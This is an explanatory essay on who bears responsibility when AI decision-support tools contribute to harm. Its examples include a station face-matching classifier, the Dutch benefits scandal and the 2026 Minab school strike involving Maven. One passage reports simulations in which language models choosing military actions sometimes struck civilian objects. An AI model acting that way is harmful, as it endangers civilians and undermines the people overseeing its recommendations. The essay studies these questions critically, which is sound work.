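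The two-person rule might not protect the traveller, because it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The Act bans most live use of such systems by police in public places, with exceptions that include searching for people suspected of certain serious crimes. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a European army's version of Lavender.

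Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from August 2026, but in July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amending law had entered into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Biometric identification falls under the earlier of the two new dates, 2 December 2027.

### Objections to relying on human control

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He concludes that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools, since an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human who checks the results. They also shift blame towards that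 human and away from whoever chose the tool.

Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for that purpose and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification and reject it. The police could test their oversight by secretly adding known false flags and counting how many the officers catch. If the officers caught 36 of 45, the force would have some evidence that they are a safeguard, but it would have to stop describing them that way if they caught only two.

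This seems a better basis for approving a classifier than a line in a manual. But the officer's check still helps the 36 people she releases, even if the police should never have bought the tool. Green's argument is stronger against using oversight to justify buying a bad tool than against having someone check the tool once it is in use.

Ben Daniel (2026) makes a similar accusation in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, arguing that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If so, individual approvals made the campaign look more careful than it was. That conclusion depends on the same disputed facts about what reviewers did.

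Other critics consider meaningful human control too vague to apply. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, notes that Article 36 meant control over individual attacks, while others use the phrase for control over a weapon system or only its critical functions. A general could have control in one sense but not another. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds an ambiguity in the philosophical account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves leave others to decide whose reasons a system must track, which reasons are relevant, and how reliably it must respond to them.

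This makes it hard to say whether an officer with three minutes and an old photograph has meaningful control. But under any threshold, a reviewer who checks only that each target is male has no meaningful control over whether the people targeted are militants. The concept is more useful for ruling out the worst arrangements than for certifying good ones.

Military supporters of decision support, by contrast, argue that faster software can improve human judgement. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, quotes Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defence, as saying that AI can improve the "quality and accuracy" of commanders' decisions as well as their speed. A commander who gets a summary in one minute instead of 30 has 29 more minutes to think about it, unless her superiors use that time to give her more targets.

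The War on the Rocks article suggests using some of that speed for oversight. A second AI system could challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds, or remind a commander that a building is next to a site of great cultural importance. The article acknowledges that software can also narrow a commander's choices by deciding which options she sees. Approving one of three proposed strikes gives her no control over a fourth option the system left out, such as waiting until the family next door has gone.

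The quality of the advice matters too. Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts in which three general-purpose language models from 2024 and 2025 chose military actions. All three sometimes targeted civilian objects, but one averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and another 0.90. These models acted alone in a game and had not been adapted for military use, so the results are weak evidence about the systems that armies use today. But they suggest that an army's choice of model could affect how many bad recommendations its officers have to catch.

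Armies could use their own records to test whether decision support improves judgement. At the September 2026 hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace urged the Pentagon to review past operations to determine whether AI-assisted systems had identified targets correctly. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon state in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI was involved. The law that mandates those reports does not specifically require this.

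## How responsibility is shared, and whether any goes missing

The knowledge and control conditions apply to one person at a time, but at least six people had a part in the innocent traveller's night in a cell. Each may be able to show that they lacked the knowledge or control that blame requires. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to what a government does that it can be hard, even in principle, to say which of them is morally responsible for the result.

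### Small parts in a serious harm

Suppose the data broker's records are as accurate as anyone else's, and the software company told the police its error rates. Suppose too that the head of purchasing compared two products and bought the better one, the official at headquarters set the threshold in the middle of the range the company recommended, the sergeant put every officer he had on the barrier, and the officer compared each face with the photograph. Innocent people still end up in cells, and it is hard to find anyone who did something seriously wrong.

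Responsibility can be as hard to assign when many people are slightly at fault as when no one is. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) examines the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a self-learning program used several dozen indicators, including income and citizenship, to assess applications for the risk of fraud. Families had to repay tens of thousands of euros over errors as minor as a missing signature, and the authorities took some families' children away. The government eventually resigned, but that did not establish which designer, manager or civil servant should have stopped the program.

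Working out how much of the harm each person caused does not solve the problem. At the station, the higher threshold would have spared 36 of the 45 innocent people, and so would an officer who compared faces with photographs. If we attribute 36 detentions to the official and 36 to an officer who followed every flag, the total is 72, although only 45 took place. For at least 27 of the travellers, a change by either the official or the officer alone would have prevented the detention, and arithmetic cannot show which of the two really caused it.

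### The responsibility gap argument

Many hands make responsibility hard to find. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004, and Robert Sparrow in 2007, that with some machines there may be none to find. Matthias was concerned with machines that learn, and Sparrow with autonomous weapons. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, examines the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

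1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and enough knowledge of what might happen.
2. When an autonomous system causes an unforeseen harm, no human had enough of either.
3. Therefore no human is morally responsible for the harm.
4. The system cannot be morally responsible either.
5. Therefore nobody is, although the harm seems to call for someone who is.

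If a weapon selects and attacks a target by itself, the second premise is at least plausible. It is much less plausible at the station, because a flag alone does not result in detention. Perhaps nobody can control which faces the classifier flags, but the officer controls whom she detains. If her sergeant has forbidden her to release people, the sergeant has that control instead.

Knowledge is more difficult. Suppose the officer detains only the 90 people whose faces fit the photographs, nine of whom are innocent. She cannot tell which nine, but anyone with the figures knows that about one person in ten will be innocent. The official who chose the threshold and the chief who approved the procedure accepted that rate. They deserve blame if it was too high, but perhaps nobody does if it was acceptable. But police also detain innocent people when an honest witness picks out the wrong man, and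 few would say that responsibility has gone missing in those cases.

The argument is stronger when the kind of mistake is new. For example, an update might make the classifier flag everyone wearing a certain type of hat, in a way no reasonable test would have revealed. Even then, the excuse holds only until someone should have noticed the pattern.

*Owning Decisions* looks for a different gap, one that decision support itself creates. It distinguishes accountability, which concerns blame and sanctions, from attributability, which concerns what an action expresses about the person who does it. The station's threshold implies a judgement about how many innocent people the police may stop to catch one more wanted person. Suppose the official never chose it but left the software's default setting in place. The detentions then reflect a judgement that nobody at the police force made. This seems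 a real loss, since the traveller can't argue with anyone who holds that view. But the official could have asked what the default meant, so the police can close this gap by requiring someone to choose the threshold and give reasons for it.

Several philosophers reject the original argument or its importance. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap, because our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new machines. Peter Königs doubts that a gap would be a problem, according to Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024). *Instrumental Robots* discusses Sven Nyholm's view that AI systems under human supervision act together with their supervisors, so we should start from how people share responsibility for what they do together.

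Porter accepts that the second premise is sometimes true but rejects the first, because responsibility traces back to the people who decided to delegate. Porter includes both those who hand over the task on the ground and those further up who design, constrain and approve the system for that purpose. At the station, this would include the sergeant as well as the chief and the company's managers. The police hand over the search for faces but keep the decision to detain, so they delegate less to a classifier than they would to an autonomous system. It would be strange if that made them less responsible.

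### A test for who has to answer

Kiener turns the gap argument around. In his view AI usually leaves too many people responsible rather than too few, provided we understand responsibility as answerability. He proposes that a person is morally answerable for a harm if two things are true:

- **Causation:** the person caused the harm or contributed to it.
- **Obligation:** the person already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

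Neither condition requires fault. Kiener borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver caused the death, and every driver has a duty to guard against accidents. The child's parents are therefore entitled to ask him what happened, and he owes them an explanation, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. If he shrugged and called it bad luck, he would insult them.

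Kiener's argument for this starts from Gardner's claim that a reason does not disappear when you fail to act on it. If you had reason to take your children to the beach today and could not, you should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. A driver who has failed to keep a child safe can no longer do so, and the next best thing includes answering to the child's parents. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people answer for what reflects their judgement, and there was nothing wrong with the driver's judgement. Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive, but he considers it the best explanation of what the driver owes.

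The officer who checks carefully and still detains an innocent man passes Kiener's test, and so has to answer for the detention. The official, the company and the broker also pass if they contributed to it. An informant whose tip nobody read does not, because the tip didn't contribute. Even a small contribution is enough to pass, though it may weaken the duty to answer. The test is only a sufficient condition, so someone who fails it might still have to answer on other grounds.

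The obligation condition excludes fewer people than one might expect, because Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing or using an AI system has a general duty to guard against its usual risks, in addition to the duties of their role. On that assumption, the university researcher who published the face-matching method might owe an explanation to a traveller at a station the researcher has never heard of. It seems better to rely only on the duties of particular roles, which would exclude the researcher but still include the official, the sergeant and the officer.

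Kiener thinks that having so many answerable people creates a practical problem. Nobody has time to question all of them, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone in a suitable position can take responsibility by declaring it, and that others can then justly hold that person answerable. The chief of police could announce that he will answer for every wrongful detention at the station. The traveller would then know whom to ask, but the company would still have to tell the chief why its classifier flagged the traveller.

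Whether this remedy works depends on who makes the declaration. A police force could require each officer to sign a statement accepting full responsibility for anyone she detains. The traveller would then have a named person to hold responsible, but the officer couldn't explain the threshold or the photograph, and she might have signed only to keep her job.

Kiener thinks there might be little need for blame if we had a fair practice of answering for harm, except where the answers reveal a fault. But an explanation does not cover lost wages or legal fees, and several people may have to share those costs.

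### Shares, full responsibility and who pays

Moral responsibility may not divide into shares that add up to 100 percent, as a bill does. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who points out that a person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. If a second officer also signs the detention order, the first officer's wrong to the traveller is not halved. Having a fellow wrongdoer is no excuse, so it should not reduce anyone's responsibility.

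Sara Bernstein, another philosopher, argues instead that responsibility should be proportional to a person's causal contribution. Kiener objects that someone who partly causes a death does not cause part of a death. Similarly, neither the company nor the officer caused particular hours of the traveller's night in a cell. Kiener thinks proportionality can survive this objection, but its results depend on what "cause" means. If two assassins shoot the same victim and causing means transferring energy, each contributes more when either bullet alone would have killed than when both were needed, but if causing means making a difference, each contributes more when both were needed. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the second result, since a flag gets a lower score when it arrives with a tip that would have been enough on its own.

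Courts have to decide who pays before philosophers settle how responsibility is shared. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main American rules. Under several liability, each defendant pays only for its own percentage of fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole amount from any defendant who is partly at fault, and that defendant can usually then claim the others' shares from them. Some states apply joint and several liability only to defendants whose percentage of fault is above a threshold, often 50% or 51%.

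Suppose a court values the traveller's loss at $10,000 and finds the now bankrupt broker 20% at fault, the software company 30% and the police force 50%.

| Rule | Company pays | Police force pays | Traveller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $3,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Others cover the broker's share in proportion | $3,750 | $6,250 | $10,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $10,000 | Up to $10,000 | $10,000 |
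| Joint and several liability above a 51% threshold | $3,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 |

Every row uses the same percentages of fault, but the rows differ in who bears the loss when a defendant can't pay. Several liability leaves it with the traveller, who did nothing wrong, while joint and several liability leaves it with the other defendants. In the last row, the traveller could collect the full amount from the police force if its share of fault were one percentage point higher.

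Under liability without fault, an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Nguyen and colleagues quote a Californian judge, Roger Traynor, who argued in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. They found no American state with such a rule for AI products in general, but the European directive discussed earlier applies one to software. Such a rule can make a careful company pay, so having to pay doesn't show that the company deserves blame.

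American law also commonly makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs. In a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. A similar rule for the police would let the traveller sue one body instead of four of its employees, though special rules often protect public bodies.

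An organisation can be at fault even when no employee is. In the station where everyone did decent work, nobody had the job of testing the whole chain from photograph to cell. The police force could have given someone that job, so it should answer for the lack of testing. This is probably the best reply to the problem of many hands, because it does not depend on finding one official who did badly enough to be blamed.

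According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2026 Colorado act that replaced the state's earlier AI law covers discrimination claims over important decisions that automated tools materially influenced. The act divides responsibility among developers and deployers, the organisations that use the tools, according to their relative fault. This rule is harder to apply than to write, because a court has to compare a developer's carelessness in training a program with an employer's carelessness in trusting it.

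### The six people at the station

A court, or a traveller looking for an explanation, can start by comparing what each person controlled with what they could know.

| Person | Controlled | Could know | Owes an explanation of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner (the broker) | Which photographs it sold and how it checked them | How many records were old or mismatched | Whether the photograph was right |
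| Developer (the software company) | How it trained the classifier and what it told customers | Error rates in its own tests | Why the classifier flagged him |
| Purchaser | Which product the police bought and on what terms | Test results, if he asked for them | Why the police use a classifier at all |
| Threshold setter | How high a score leads to a flag | How many innocent people each threshold would flag | Why he accepted 45 false flags when nine were possible |
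| Supervisor (the sergeant) | Time per traveller, training and permission to release | How long officers take and how often they disagree with a flag | Whether the officer had a fair chance to find the mistake |
| Officer | Whether to detain this traveller | His face, documents and answers | Why she believed he was the wanted man |

The officer and the threshold setter could not easily correct each other's mistakes, because only the officer could know anything about this particular traveller at the time, and only the threshold setter could choose how many innocent people she would have to deal with.

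Sattlegger and colleagues describe duties that fit several rows. Drawing on Jeroen van den Hoven's earlier work, they argue that people who must depend on a system should accept its output only after investigating whether the system is trustworthy. The more harm a wrong output could do, the more thoroughly they must investigate. Designers must make it possible for users to meet this obligation. Sattlegger and colleagues also use the political philosopher Robert Goodin's account of supervision, in which a supervisor makes sure that some process will bring about the result, checks from time to time that it still works, and changes it if it doesn't.

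These duties affect one another. If the sergeant gives the officer only six seconds per flag, she can investigate less, so she is less to blame for missing the mistake and he is more to blame for limiting her time. If he gives her ten minutes and she spends them on her phone, more of the blame is hers. But both can also be fully to blame, each for a separate failure.

### Moral crumple zones

In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish called human operators a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for an accident they could not fully control. By taking the blame, they protect the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

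*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish's explanation of how a pilot comes to be blamed for an accident. The main causes may lie in the interaction between pilot and automation, but no certification covers that interaction. If the autopilot has not failed in a way its own certification recognises, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. The paper finds the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, the reactor accident at Chernobyl, and a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car. It predicts that hospitals will repeat the pattern when a chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines and a nurse, whose job is now to check the chatbot, fails to notice.

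*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) gives the military example of an American strike that hit a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. The armed forces punished some of the personnel involved, but nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the human and technical systems that had led to the strike. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) counts at least 42 dead and wants the Pentagon to bear the blame for such mistakes. The Kunduz strike did not follow an AI system's recommendation, so moral crumple zones can arise without AI.

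The idea is that onlookers blame the nearest human heavily, and more than that human deserves. Experiments can test how onlookers assign blame, but they cannot by themselves establish how much blame anyone deserves, which is a moral question.

### Whom onlookers blame

Some early evidence comes from *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad and colleagues, 2018), which described fatal car crashes to participants and varied whether a human or a machine drove and which of them could step in. When both made a mistake, participants consistently blamed the machine less than the human. When one driver stepped in unnecessarily and caused a death, participants blamed that driver more. According to Nguyen and colleagues, however, another team found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation it tested.

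Decision support is more like a warning system than a second driver. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared AI-powered and purely mechanical warning systems in cars. Participants judged that the AI-powered system shared responsibility with the human driver, but the mechanical one did not. Calling a system "AI" may therefore lead onlookers to hold the human less responsible, even when the system only advises.

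Participants in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) judged humans and AI programs that made or advised on bail decisions. They blamed humans and programs to a similar degree for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions, but they assigned humans more responsibility in other senses, such as having duties. If a program cannot justify its decisions, people may turn to the nearest human for an explanation.

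Three studies from 2026 produced the averages below. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues told 602 people about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague. The team had falsified clients' finances or, in a milder version, mixed up file numbers. Participants divided responsibility between the two teammates on a slider from 0 to 100. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* gave each of 300 adults one of three stories about a reviewer whose AI-assisted decision had overlooked mitigating evidence, and asked for ratings from 1 to 7. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* asked for separate ratings of a human, an AI system and its developer.

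| Study | Situation | Human | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Loan team, serious harm | About 65 | About 35 | Not an option |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Loan team, minor harm | 65 | 35 | Not an option |
| *AI involvement scenarios* | AI finds documents | 5.56 | 1.99 | Not rated |
| *AI involvement scenarios* | AI recommends, reviewer can reject | 4.44 | 3.22 | Not rated |
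| *AI involvement scenarios* | AI does most of the analysis | 3.87 | 4.76 | Not rated |
| *Human Attribution of Causality* | Condition with more blame for the human | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| *Human Attribution of Causality* | Condition with less blame for the human | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

In the loan study, the employee received 51 to 54 points when his teammate was a colleague, over ten points fewer than when it was an AI system. Participants thought the AI system had less autonomy than a human colleague would, and this statistically accounted for somewhat less than half of the difference. But the slider let them blame only the two teammates. Using it also meant treating responsibility as something divided into shares, since each point given to the employee was one fewer for the AI system. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their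 hypotheses and analysis in advance.

The last two rows look quite different because participants could also blame the developer. Blame for the human varied greatly between the conditions, from the most in one to the least in the other, while blame for the developer stayed around 80. Participants could blame the human heavily and the developer nearly as much, which Zimmerman would allow.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), an earlier study of hiring decisions, also suggests that onlookers can extend blame to an AI system's developer. Participants blamed the developer of a discriminatory system more than the developer of one that did not discriminate. The more harmful they found a decision, the more they blamed everyone, but the link was strongest for the developer.

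The nearest human is often blamed most, though this depends partly on whom the researchers list as candidates for blame. Onlookers also seem to consider the machine's role. In the legal study, they held the reviewer less responsible than the AI system when it did most of the analysis and he only checked for obvious procedural errors. That study changed the AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and his chances to intervene together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

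Military evidence is similar. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public. The more autonomous the machine was, the less people blamed the drone operator for a mistake that killed civilians. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* also reports that participants held supervisors more responsible for a supervised AI system than for a fully autonomous one. A machine that supports decisions has little autonomy, so an officer who approves a strike on its advice can expect more blame than one who launches an autonomous weapon.

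### Where blame for a machine goes in court

A court cannot find an AI system at fault, so jurors who blame one have to assign that blame to someone else. To study how they do this, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a system that deleted a business's data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the person using the system, the company deploying it and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system is not a legal person, and they divided the fault again among the other three.

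Of the participants who passed the checks, 36% at first gave the system some of the fault. Three of them made the same division in one case, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the system. Their second answers were quite different:

| Juror | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the system's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
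| Moved fault towards victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The third juror gave the company less fault than before, even though it was the company's own system that was no longer on the list. Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage. If the company should absorb the system's whole share, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 divisions of fault that had given the system a share. The count falls to 26 of 95 if it is fair to raise everyone's share in proportion. How often blame leaks therefore depends on who ought to answer for the system, which the experiment cannot settle.

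Because blame can shift to victims, it is not enough to look only at operators. A jury that can no longer blame the station's classifier might assign more fault to the officer, or to the traveller for leaving his identity document at home. If compensation is reduced by the victim's share of fault, a traveller who is assigned more fault would pay for part of the classifier's mistake.

### Blamed and blameworthy

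None of these studies shows that the nearest human receives more blame than they deserve. To show that, researchers would need cases in which they could first defend a view of how much blame the person deserves. They could tell half the participants that the sergeant had forbidden the officer to release anyone, and the other half that she was free to decide. If both groups blamed her equally, the first group would be ignoring her lack of control. If the first group blamed her much less, onlookers would be fairer than the idea of a moral crumple zone suggests.

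Even fair onlookers can reach an unfair verdict if they hear only about the officer. In a study, researchers choose whom participants can blame, and after a real detention or strike, the organisation often makes that choice when it decides what to investigate. Elish's pilot takes the blame because of what certification leaves out, and that would be a problem even if the public had no bias against pilots. An inquiry at the station should therefore ask about all six people before it decides whether the officer did wrong.

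Blaming operators too little is also a problem. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a worry that soldiers will be less careful if they can blame their technology afterwards. The American survey gives that worry some support, since the public excuses operators more as machines become more autonomous. But commanders and suppliers also have less reason to fix a bad threshold or a three-minute limit if the operator takes the blame for every mistake.

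## A military case: the strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It was the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, and lessons were under way. The school stood on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. American target files still listed it as a military site.

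The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg reconstruction published in the Los Angeles Times and based largely on unnamed officials, reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry linked the strike to an American missile, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

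Counts of the dead differ. Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren, although Shalev's breakdown of his figure adds up to 155. Independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. UN investigators put the total at over 150, including about 120 children, according to Daily Sabah's *UN investigators find evidence of likely US war crimes in Iran* (2026). Iranian authorities told the New York Times in March that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives Iranian state media's count as 168 children and 14 teachers. The Jerusalem Post attributed the figure of 168 children to Iranian officials in March. The higher counts therefore date from the first weeks after the strike, but that doesn't show that they are wrong.

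The Pentagon began a full investigation in March, and officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since. Most of what the public knows about the decisions behind the strike therefore comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

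### From a database entry to a launch

The chain starts with an entry in the target database. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the IRGC base inside one compound, according to The New Arab. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for playground games. But nobody corrected the entry. The New York Times reported that Centcom officers created the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

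An intelligence analyst had noticed the change and logged remarks about it in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database, according to the Los Angeles Times. CNN's sources, cited by The New Arab, say a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes but its findings never reached the database. The two accounts may describe the same lapse.

In the last days of February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the investigation said the demand left staff much less time to finalise the targets.

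Staff entered the Minab site, still classified as an IRGC facility, into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs, suggests targets and helps staff rank them. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take hours, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The school was among the targets recommended for the first day.

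Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, though it is not clear why. Three sources told CNN, however, that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency".

The Pentagon also had specialists who worked out where civilians were and suggested less dangerous ways to strike. It had expanded these teams after a drone strike in Kabul mistakenly killed ten civilians in August 2021. Hegseth later cut several of these teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because someone had decided not to involve them in planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory.

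Lawyers and operational commanders normally review a target before a crew fires at it, but the Pentagon has not named whoever approved this one. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that UN investigators concluded the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. That is hard to reconcile with a strike that simply followed an old entry, although both could be true if the intelligence placed him somewhere in the former compound and nobody checked which part the army still used.

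### Human error or too much reliance on AI?

Three weeks after the strike, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that analysts had missed the school's new walls and separate entrance, and public information about the school. By this account, AI would probably have prevented the mistake, because software can compare old and new satellite images or search the internet. But in September, investigators told Bloomberg that staff had relied too heavily on AI.

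| Account | What went wrong | Part played by software | Who provided the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, March | Analysts missed changes or failed to record them | Not to blame, and might have caught the error | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign |
| CNN, July | Officials ignored warnings to re-verify | Gave the warnings | Three unnamed sources |
| Bloomberg, September | Many small failures, including old data, haste and staff cuts | Staff trusted Maven too much | Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation |
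| Palantir, September | Not stated | No evidence that its software was at fault | A company spokesperson |

Albergotti's sources and the investigators mostly answer different questions. His sources explain how the false entry came about and why it lasted, while the investigators also explain why nobody caught it before the launch. Relying too much on a machine is itself a human error, so both accounts can be true.

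People also mean different things by "AI". Some of the early reporting concerned Claude, a language model that summarises documents inside Maven. The legal researcher Marta Bo concluded in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that Claude was unlikely to have been the main cause. She could be right about Claude even if staff put too much trust in Maven as a whole.

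CNN's account is harder to combine with Bloomberg's. If staff expected a warning and none came, they made an error of omission, like Skitka's students who missed events that their aid failed to announce. If a warning came and officials dismissed it to save time, they relied on the machine less than they should have, which is not automation bias. Both could have happened, to different people or on different platforms. Bloomberg's sources are the closest to the evidence, but they are describing an investigation of their own institution, and nobody outside it can check what they say.

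Palantir's spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The spokesperson was denying what Hart calls role-responsibility, since the statement is about which duties the company had. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from the contract's description.

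The contract does not show whether Palantir knew about this misunderstanding. The company has staff at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa who keep the software running. If they heard officers say that Maven would catch old data, the company should have corrected the officers, whatever the contract's terms. No source quoted so far claims that staff heard this.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This shows that the check was technically possible, but not that the company had a duty to provide it earlier. American courts generally refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly because that would discourage repairs.

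### Would the strike have happened without Maven?

Suppose that *E* stands for the false entry, *S* for the choice of the site as a first-day target, *N* for nobody rechecking it in time, and *H* for the strike. Each is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. On the published accounts, the strike needed all of the first three:

*H* = min(*E*, *S*, *N*)

The false entry is a but-for cause of the strike, and it had been wrong for years before Maven recommended anything. Maven's part in the choice of the site is less clear. Albergotti's sources say the compound was probably on a list that Centcom had compiled over decades, and the IRGC's navy was a high priority for Centcom in February. Planners would probably have chosen the site without a recommendation, in which case the recommendation is not a but-for cause. It would still be a cause under the NESS test if the planners chose the site because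 Maven recommended it, much as the first message the officer opens is a cause even though a second one is left unread.

Maven may also have affected whether anyone rechecked the site. Let *T* stand for staff trusting Maven to flag old data, and *O* for the time pressure that followed from the order. If either was enough to prevent a recheck, then:

*N* = max(*T*, *O*)

If staff both trusted Maven and were in a hurry, their trust and haste are like the flag and the tip that reach the officer together. Neither is a but-for cause, but both are causes under the NESS test. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and the false entry a degree of 1. But if staff would have found time to recheck had they not relied on Maven, their trust was necessary for the strike and its degree is also 1. The interviews in the Pentagon's investigation might show which account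 is right.

All this assumes that the United States would have attacked 1,000 targets on the first day in any case, but it might not have been able to without software that prepares lists in minutes. Without such software, it might have struck the compound a week later, after someone had looked at a recent photograph, or at the same hour, using a list that a larger staff had prepared by hand. So whether the school would have survived without Maven depends on what the Pentagon would have used instead.

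The software's role is easier to see in another American attack. Shortly after US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, details emerged of a strike on a nearby vehicle that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, a farm labourer called Barakat. Drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven had detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in the attack. If that is accurate, the men would probably have driven home unharmed if Maven had not detected the vehicle. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

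### Later decisions and lesser contributions

A commander's approval probably did not break the legal link between the database mistake and the deaths, although the people responsible for the database could argue that a later decision did. Like the officer who has been misled about error rates, a commander who approves a target because the file describes a military base is not making an informed decision to attack a school. The crew that launched the missiles had even less information and was under orders.

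Officials who ignored warnings would be different, if CNN's sources are right, because they knew the intelligence was old and chose not to check it. That may have been reckless, but it might not relieve whoever maintained the database of responsibility. An out-of-date target list is dangerous because someone in a hurry may rely on it to bomb a building. Under the scope-of-risk test, the deaths are therefore the kind of harm that made neglecting the entry wrongful. The person who ordered the faster pace has even less reason to blame the hurried staff, because the order made them hurry.

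The Defense Intelligence Agency and Palantir both made the strike easier, but nothing published so far suggests complicity in Lepora and Goodin's sense, since both presumably thought they were helping to attack a military base. A charge of aiding and abetting would also require an underlying crime. These suppliers may still have to answer for their own carelessness.

Cutting the civilian-harm teams is a different kind of contribution because it removed a safeguard. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site, so the cuts may or may not have been a cause of these deaths. But they probably made such mistakes more likely across the whole campaign, and Hegseth can be asked to justify that risk even if a review would have missed this school.

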